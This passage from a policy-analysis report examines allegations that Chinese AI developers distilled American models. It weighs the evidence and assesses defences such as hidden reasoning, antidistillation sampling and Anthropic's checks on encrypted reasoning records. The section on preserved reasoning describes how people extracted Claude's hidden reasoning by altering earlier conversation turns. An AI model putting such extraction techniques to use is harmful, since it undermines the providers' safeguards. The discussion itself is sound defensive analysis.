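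The two positions are closer than they appear in the Washington debate. Even if distillation is only the first step in acquiring each new skill, it could still shorten the time a follower needs to acquire it. The two sides disagree about how long the follower would take to get started without a teacher model, and neither the officials nor their critics have published an estimate.

### The lag between open and closed models

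Several groups measure how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so both sides of the distillation debate use these figures as evidence.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average rose to six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the leading model's. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. It warns that the method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their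 best models.

Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and counted the days between the release of an open model's weights and the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
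| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports six to seven months on cyber tasks.

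The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models lag American ones by a steady interval, and that a cycle of a few months, from distilling an American model to releasing a Chinese one, explains this better than independent innovation does. It says the American lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation. Epoch AI also finds an average lag of seven months for all Chinese models since 2023, but the gap has not been very steady, varying between four and 14 months.

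Even a steady lag would have explanations other than distillation. Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap has changed little because the compute gap has changed little. Followers also copy published methods, hire people who know how the leaders work, and gain confidence from seeing that something is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its protein-structure model, a small academic team got fairly close to its accuracy within seven months, working from a high-level description of the design. The team's model scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that the team may have used half as much compute as DeepMind.

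The effect of distillation is hard to separate from other causes, as with DeepSeek's R1. R1 approached the performance of OpenAI's o1 in about four months with perhaps a tenth of the compute, although the compute figure for o1 is a speculative guess. Training on OpenAI's outputs may have helped, but so may DeepSeek's own efficiency improvements and the knowledge that reinforcement learning on checkable problems worked.

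Raschka's table has the same difficulty. Meta, which has plenty of chips, released Llama 3.1 71 days behind the frontier. Moonshot, which has far fewer chips and has been accused of large-scale distillation, released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. Amazon also has plenty of computing power, but its model was nearly six months behind. A model's lag behind the frontier therefore cannot show, on its own, what distillation contributed.

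### Models trained without a teacher

If a model reached the frontier with no teacher data, that would show that distillation is not essential. R1-Zero only partly meets this condition. DeepSeek gave it no example traces, but its pre-training data contained text from OpenAI's models.

Microsoft AI says in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) that it trained a reasoning model without distilling from any other company's models. The Stack, a trade publication, reports the broader claim that the training data contained no synthetic or AI-generated content. Microsoft reports that the model scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025 and matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

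Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 117 days before Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft, which claims to have used no outside teacher, was therefore about four months behind on this one benchmark, the same as Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in that period. LabIndex, a site that summarises technical reports on models, lists 30 trillion training tokens for Microsoft's model, which uses 35 billion parameters for each token. That implies about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, similar to Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5.

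This is the best public evidence that followers can keep up without copying, but Microsoft produced the scores itself and sells the model to businesses partly on the clean origin of its data. Keeping AI-written text out of 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code would be very difficult, and no outsider appears to have checked whether Microsoft did. Microsoft also invested heavily in its own training environments and has long been OpenAI's partner, so it may have had money, data and knowledge that a smaller follower lacks. If the claim is true, it shows that a rich company can do without a teacher, but not that Moonshot or MiniMax could have done so in the same time.

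### Other tests

If distillation were the main cause of followers' progress, cutting off access should make them fall behind. Both of Moonshot's releases in Raschka's table came after Anthropic's accusation in February 2026, and the second had a shorter lag than the first. This counts against the expectation that exposure would slow Moonshot down, but it is not a clean test because Moonshot could have kept the text it already had, opened new accounts or turned to another company's model. American agencies were still accusing Chinese companies of distillation in September.

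Spending on experiments may be more revealing. A company that learns from the frontier should need fewer experiments of its own and devote a larger share of its research computing to final training runs. Epoch AI checked this against the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Of the two, only MiniMax fit the prediction, and only MiniMax was named in Anthropic's accusation, as one would expect if distillation reduced the need for experiments. But Epoch AI had only three companies to compare and calls the evidence inconclusive. A company could also need fewer experiments because it read papers or hired well.

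To measure directly how much distillation saves, a developer could train the same model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, and give both versions the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek ran a similar comparison on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the distilled version had no reinforcement learning and learned from DeepSeek's own model rather than a rival's. The developers accused of distillation could run the test at full scale, and may have done so privately, but they have little reason to publish a result that shows how much they relied on a competitor.

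## The allegations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

American companies and officials have accused at least six Chinese developers of distilling American models. A company that sells access to its model can count requests and often trace them to a customer, but cannot see what the customer does with the answers. So unless a Chinese developer has published what it did, the claim that it trained on those answers is an inference, and the claim that this training made its model much better is a further inference.

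### OpenAI and DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Later that month OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have used its data without permission to train a rival, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation but gave no details. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft also began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data improperly, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. Bloomberg reported at the time that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

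David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither he nor the two companies published this evidence, so outsiders could not tell how many requests were made, what they contained or which models received them.

Outsiders had one clue of their own, which was that DeepSeek's V3 model, on which R1 is built, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Lambert explains that some Chinese models now say they are Claude because a model trained to predict text learns the phrases that recur in it, including the teacher's name. But by 2024 the web contained many of ChatGPT's answers, so V3 could have learned the name from ordinary web pages even if no one at DeepSeek had ever prompted OpenAI's models.

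DeepSeek's fullest answer came in September 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in Nature. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's pre-training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pre-training. In its published replies to the paper's referees, it said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Nature's news team that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other groups' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without such examples.

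The technical evidence supports DeepSeek on the central question of whether OpenAI's models taught R1 to reason. R1-Zero learned to reason without example traces, and a Qwen model that predated OpenAI's o1 did the same to a lesser degree. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning traces from customers, so DeepSeek could not simply have bought them. But this does not explain the API traffic that Microsoft reported. DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's models for something else, such as writing chat examples, cleaning data or comparing its own models with OpenAI's.

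### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's counts

OpenAI raised the issue again in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. The Taipei Times reported that OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI concluded that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and was using the outputs to train R1's successor. The published account of the memo doesn't give the number of accounts or requests. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said that DeepSeek had "ripped off OpenAI" to build its model, although the 2025 evidence had not shown this.

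Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, which Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

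| Company | Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
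| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning and long tasks |

Anthropic says it attributed the three February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but Anthropic would be taking a considerable risk if it made such specific ones without good records.

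The volume figures are less certain. Anthropic says Chinese developers often buy access from resellers, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two when it counted. In its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, labels the figures as a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

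The Alibaba campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, or only about 26 per account, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

These patterns are the main evidence that the developers wanted training data. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Ordinary customers would seldom need that, but it is useful for teaching a student model to reason. Claude's response would be a plausible reconstruction, which need not match the reasoning it had actually used. Anthropic says DeepSeek likely wanted the reworded political answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics,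 though this is a guess about DeepSeek's purpose.

The case against MiniMax is the strongest of the four. Anthropic detected the campaign while MiniMax was still training its next model, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The speed of the switch suggests organised collection, although a company that used Claude only for everyday programming might also have moved to the newer model.

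Some of the traffic, however, was probably everyday programming. American agencies later reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. That would breach Anthropic's rules on access from China, but it differs from training a model on Claude's answers. Published counts do not show how many of the 13 million exchanges were of each kind.

Anthropic's statement that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American capabilities goes well beyond its data. Anthropic knows what outputs it sent them, but not how their finished models would have performed without those outputs. It also has a stake in the answer, because the same post argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, a policy Anthropic has long supported.

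The announcement drew little sympathy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded to train its models. He also noted that it had announced no lawsuits against the three Chinese companies. A lawsuit could have made some of the evidence public. The charge of hypocrisy is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but it doesn't help establish whether the campaigns took place.

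Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that Alibaba did not comment on the June letter. In the letter, Anthropic said distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, a restricted model with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic could not establish this forecast about future models from the exchanges it had counted.

### The White House memorandum

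The federal government adopted the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he accused mainly China-based actors of extracting American capabilities through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes him as putting the number of proxy accounts in the tens of thousands. This is consistent with Anthropic's February figure, and the quoted passages contain no new measurements. The Chinese embassy dismissed the claims as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

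A House Foreign Affairs Committee report from the previous week gives more detail on how people in China get access to American models. According to ASIS's summary, the committee found a trade in resold accounts and in software that forwards requests to the models. Developers had copied and modified two of the public software projects about 11,000 times. On the shopping site Taobao, some of the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions. The committee named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities among the customers of services built on such software.

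This is good evidence that access restrictions can be bypassed, but it also makes the distillation figures harder to interpret, because a market that size must serve many students, programmers and small companies who simply want to use Claude. SCSP also cautions that a relay service does not prove that all its customers are distilling.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its high benchmark scores set off the sharpest dispute so far. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, to develop K3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between routes to American models to avoid detection. He published no evidence. Axios' *White House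 draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration was trying to condemn covert distillation while defending open-weight models and ordinary distillation.

Critics objected to the dates. Braden Hancock, an AI researcher and co-founder of Snorkel AI, said Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that two weeks was too short to collect so much data, train a model and release it. The period was short partly because of the American government. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, recounts that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it disabled the model for everyone within hours. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

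Hancock leaves out the brief period before 12 June when customers could already use Fable, and overstates the difficulty of collecting data. At the daily rate Anthropic reported for the Alibaba campaign, a distiller could gather about 9.6 million exchanges in the 15 days from 1 to 16 July. MiniMax had shown that a prepared company can redirect its requests to a new model within a day. The agencies' later claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable is therefore quite plausible.

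Using that data in K3 would have been much harder. Moonshot would have had to filter the answers, fine-tune a very large model on them, repeat at least some of its reinforcement learning and test the result, all before 16 July. It might have managed a short late round of fine-tuning aimed at one or two skills, but it could not have redone the pre-training and would have had little time for more reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that training on Fable's answers probably had no effect on K3, although it could help later models.

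SiliconANGLE also quotes Lambert's broader argument that if copying outputs were enough, any developer could now catch up with K3 by training on its answers, and nobody has. This is a good reason to doubt that distillation alone can produce a model like K3, but distillation could still have contributed.

The argument over Fable has somewhat distracted from Moonshot's alleged use of older models. Almost five months before K3 came out, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of conducting 3.4 million exchanges with earlier versions of Claude, which left plenty of time to use them. If Moonshot used Claude to help train K3, it more likely relied on those exchanges than on two weeks with Fable. Moonshot had not commented on the accusation when SiliconANGLE reported it.

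### The September advisory and its dates

The most detailed public list of accusations is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. For several of the companies, they list the American models involved and the skills the company wanted.

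They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on twelve American models to train R1 and V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table lists when customers could first use each of the twelve models and the first version of V3 or R1 that each could have influenced.

| American model in the advisory | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek model it could have influenced |
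|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Original V3, or the R1 update of May 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
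| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1 at the very earliest, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Only two of the twelve certainly existed when DeepSeek released the original R1, and nine almost certainly did not. The agencies may have meant "R1 and V3" to include all later versions with those names, but they mention R1's release in early 2025 and don't say that they mean its successors. Even if they did, their dates would be wrong, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025.

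The agencies' list also leaves out OpenAI's o1, the model that mattered most in the 2025 dispute. It was the obvious teacher for R1 because it was the best-known reasoning model available while DeepSeek was developing its own. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not write long hidden traces as o1 does. The skills the agencies say DeepSeek extracted are also mostly unrelated to R1's main strength. They include legal work, creative writing, question answering, coaching and general "reasoning capabilities", but not mathematics. The advisory is therefore weak evidence that the original R1 learned to reason from an American model, though it may well describe what DeepSeek did later in 2025.

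The accusation against MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax used to improve M2. But M2 came out in October 2025, about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so again only a later version could have benefited.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use, so using it required no deception. It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that would have been of little use for training a model in 2025 or 2026. The agencies repeat the claim that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3, but they do not address the objection about the dates.

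These errors may have arisen because the agencies had records of requests from each company and attributed them to its best-known models when they wrote the summary. In that case, the records could be accurate even where the claims about training are wrong. The agencies may also have classified evidence, but no one can check that from the public version.

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted American outputs but don't establish how much the finished models depend on them. The advisory's reference to "billions" of tokens also seems low given Anthropic's figures. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, the Alibaba campaign alone would have produced about 288 billion. Either the exchanges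 were much shorter than outside analysts assume or the agencies used "billions" loosely.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's V3 report says that the figure covers only the official training runs and excludes earlier research and experiments. Buying the distillation data would have added little to the figure. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000, which is less than 2 per cent of $5.6 million. The agencies have a stronger case if "true cost" means what the American companies spent on building the teacher models.

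The agencies are more careful about the role of the Chinese state, saying the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a weaker claim than direction, and that the agencies hedge even this claim. It also reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

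### How the timing fits the benchmark record

Chinese models probably did much of their catching up before the period in which the agencies describe distillation campaigns, which starts from "at least late 2024". SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Reading from a chart, it puts the gap at roughly 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025, so the gap grew during the first year of that period. If covert distillation were the main reason Chinese models caught up, the gap should have narrowed most while the campaigns were running.

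These are visual estimates from a few selected dates, and some distillation surely took place before late 2024. The gap might also have grown faster without distillation. Later figures in the same report put Fable at 163 and K3 at 158, so the gap had narrowed again by summer 2026. SCSP says convergence does not establish causation, and it credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

### What Chinese researchers have published

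The best evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models comes from their own publications. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published on 17 November and carried by The Straits Times, describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. This evidence does not depend on account records, because the researchers reported the training themselves.

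A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, describes something similar. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for dividing a programming problem among several AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found that Chinese companies had developed software to automate the process and that specialist workers prepared the training material.

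These papers describe open research on modest models, some of it using teacher models that were already well behind the frontier. They make it hard to claim that Chinese developers never train on the outputs of American models, but they do not reveal what went into Alibaba's largest Qwen models or K3. The researchers' decision to publish suggests that they saw nothing shameful in the work, and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal.

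The documentary evidence on the Chinese government's role is mixed. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make models cheaper for industry. But the government documents Reuters reviewed do not tell companies to distil American models, and a factory could just as well use a small model distilled from a Chinese one, such as DeepSeek or Qwen.

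### China's replies

The Chinese government first answered the K3 accusation directly on 27 July, when a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also cited the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models, an argument close to Hancock's about K3. A short interval makes it harder to copy the newest American model, but a company that had been distilling the previous one for months could also follow quickly.

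The ministry then accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models for their research and training. It added that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The Georgetown researchers who translated the statement observed that the ministry denied the practice while arguing that it was common in both countries.

The counter-accusation is partly true. Cursor and, reportedly, Thinking Machines built models using Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published the model's weights, so neither company needed fake accounts to get access. SCSP treats distillation as acceptable unless a developer deceives the provider or evades its access controls. By that standard, the American examples differ from the campaigns Anthropic describes. They do show that Washington cannot object to distillation itself without also condemning American companies.

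The ministry replied to the September advisory the day after it appeared. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) reported that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from one another's models. The spokesperson threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory made unusually specific accusations but did not include the records a reader would need to test them.

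Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. According to The Straits Times, American commerce officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting where there had been theft, though it made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of training data begins. At least some of them seem to think the distinction matters, whatever the commerce ministry says in public.

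Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had a chance to discuss the dispute in November, when Xi hosted Trump at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi promoted AI cooperation beforehand (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*), while American chip restrictions remained a source of tension. ChinaTechNews' *APEC live* (2026) highlights promises on energy supplies and nuclear risk among the results. It is unclear whether Xi and Trump discussed distillation.

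## How developers try to stop distillation

While the dispute between Washington and Beijing continues, American developers are hiding their models' reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. Researchers and officials have also suggested spoiling the answers sent to suspected distillers, and members of Congress have proposed new laws. The surest protection is not to sell the model at all, but then the developer loses the income that pays for training it.

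### Hiding the reasoning

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much less a student learns when it sees only a teacher's answers and not its reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Some students trained on questions with only the answers, and others on reasoning traces from a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of test problems the students solved afterwards.

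| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Traces from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | about 57 | 15.2 |

The traces accounted for nearly all of the improvement on GSM8K, but on MATH they added only one to five points over training on answers alone. The GSM8K jump probably overstates the value of a trace, because a model that scores below 1 per cent on school arithmetic is likely failing to set out its work in the form the test expects, which it could learn from any competent worked solution. The last row supports this explanation, since a free 7-billion-parameter model taught the student about as well as the three commercial ones did. Hiding traces can therefore protect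 only skills that no open-weight model can yet teach.

Allouah and colleagues also tested the short summaries that some providers return instead of full traces. Students trained on these summaries improved less than those trained on full traces, but still a good deal, and generally more than those trained on answers alone.

Summaries help even more on long tasks. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained two versions of each of two Qwen models on the work of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model whose reasoning customers cannot read. They trained one version only on Luna's actions, such as the commands it ran, and the other on both the actions and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's API returns. AppWorld tests whether a model can run errands through everyday apps, and SWE-bench Verified tests real programming fixes. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

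| Model | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (teacher) | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, actions only | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, actions and summaries | 48.2 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, actions only | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, actions and summaries | 59.1 | 35.2 |

The students improved several times over without seeing any of the hidden reasoning, though they remained far behind Luna, and the programming results for trained students come from single runs. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that such students already reason well about single questions and fail mainly at finishing long tasks, so they most need to see the teacher's actions. A provider can't hide those actions, because the customer's computer has to execute them.

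The researchers also ran the experiment with an open-weight teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, whose full traces they could read. On AppWorld, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 17.9 per cent when trained on actions alone, 29.2 on actions with full traces and 34.5 on actions with short summaries. A provider that encrypts the trace but returns a summary may therefore give away most of what it meant to protect. Judging by the study's figures, if OpenAI dropped the summaries, the smaller student would score 13 points lower on AppWorld and 10 points lower on SWE-bench, but honest customers would lose their only view of the model's reasoning.

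A distiller can also try to guess the missing reasoning. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a plausible trace for any question and final answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on Luna's answers with these traces added scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 higher on MATH-500 than a student trained on the answers alone. In tests with open teachers, students often did better with the invented traces than with the real ones.

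Shen and colleagues do not claim to have recovered the teacher's actual reasoning. When a judge model compared reconstructions with a teacher's true trace, it preferred the reconstruction based on that teacher's own answer about 57 to 65 per cent of the time (chance would be 50). But an invented trace only has to be useful for training a student, and many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. The scores come from one run each with a very small student, so they are weak evidence about a frontier-scale model.

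Some distillers have tried to extract the real traces from the service. *Preserved thinking* describes Anthropic's response. The company's API gives each customer an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, which the customer's software sends back on the next turn so that Claude can continue its train of thought. Anthropic found that people could get Claude to reveal the record's contents by altering the earlier conversation. The API now returns an error if anything before the record has changed. This check applies to every account on Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest restricted and general models. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most of the abuse in new accounts. On several models, a record also works only in the account that created it and linked accounts, so a distiller who loses an account can't use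 its records in an unlinked one.

This also burdens honest developers. Many programs shorten old parts of a long conversation or change the model's tools halfway through, and those programs now need rewriting. Developers can instead let the API discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that the model may then write significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for.

### Making the outputs teach badly

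A provider that wants to show its model's reasoning can try to change it so that a person can still use it and a student model learns little from it. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The provider keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student. As the teacher writes, the software estimates how much each possible next token would help the stand-in if it trained on it, and makes the helpful ones less likely. Allouah and colleagues write the general rule as

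$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a possible output, and the two $\pi$ terms are its probability with and without the defence. The value $v$ measures how useful the output would be to a student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the teacher, but only the first is useful to a student. If $\lambda v$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the first output's probability falls from 50 to 27 per cent.

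At high strength the traces deteriorate visibly. In one published example, sensible reasoning gives way to the word "raiding" over and over.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on a student that trained equally on everything it received. A real distiller would look at the data first, so Allouah and colleagues built an adaptive student that estimates how useful each trace is and learns more from the better ones. They also devised a defence called product of experts, which needs less compute. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of the stand-in, which suppresses text that only the teacher would have written. All these tests used DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher.

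| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Ordinary student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | about 57 | 56.7 | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | about 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 81.6 | about 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
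| MATH | Product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score by five points and the ordinary student's by 23. When the student is adaptive, it and the teacher each lose about five points. The defense would then harm honest customers as much as the distiller, and the provider would need almost three times as long to write each answer. The defense is probably even less effective than this result suggests, because the adaptive student only re-weighted the traces it already had. A distiller with money could also request new traces or rewrite the poor ones.

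The defence is also sensitive to the choice of stand-in model. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter stand-in with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and kept the same strength setting, the teacher's own accuracy fell to 21 per cent. They had to halve the setting to make the teacher usable again.

A defence can also score well while removing most of the reasoning that customers see. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues reported that rewriting traces after the teacher had finished cut a student's GSM8K accuracy from 57.7 per cent to 8.6 per cent, while the teacher's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the public data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, which is of little more use to a customer than no reasoning at all.

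All these experiments used small models and school or competition mathematics, where a program can check answers and good training material is easy to tell from bad. Altered text might do more harm in fields where the distiller can't check it. No provider is known to use either method on a commercial service, and slower text generation alone would be a strong reason not to.

### Spoiling answers for suspects only

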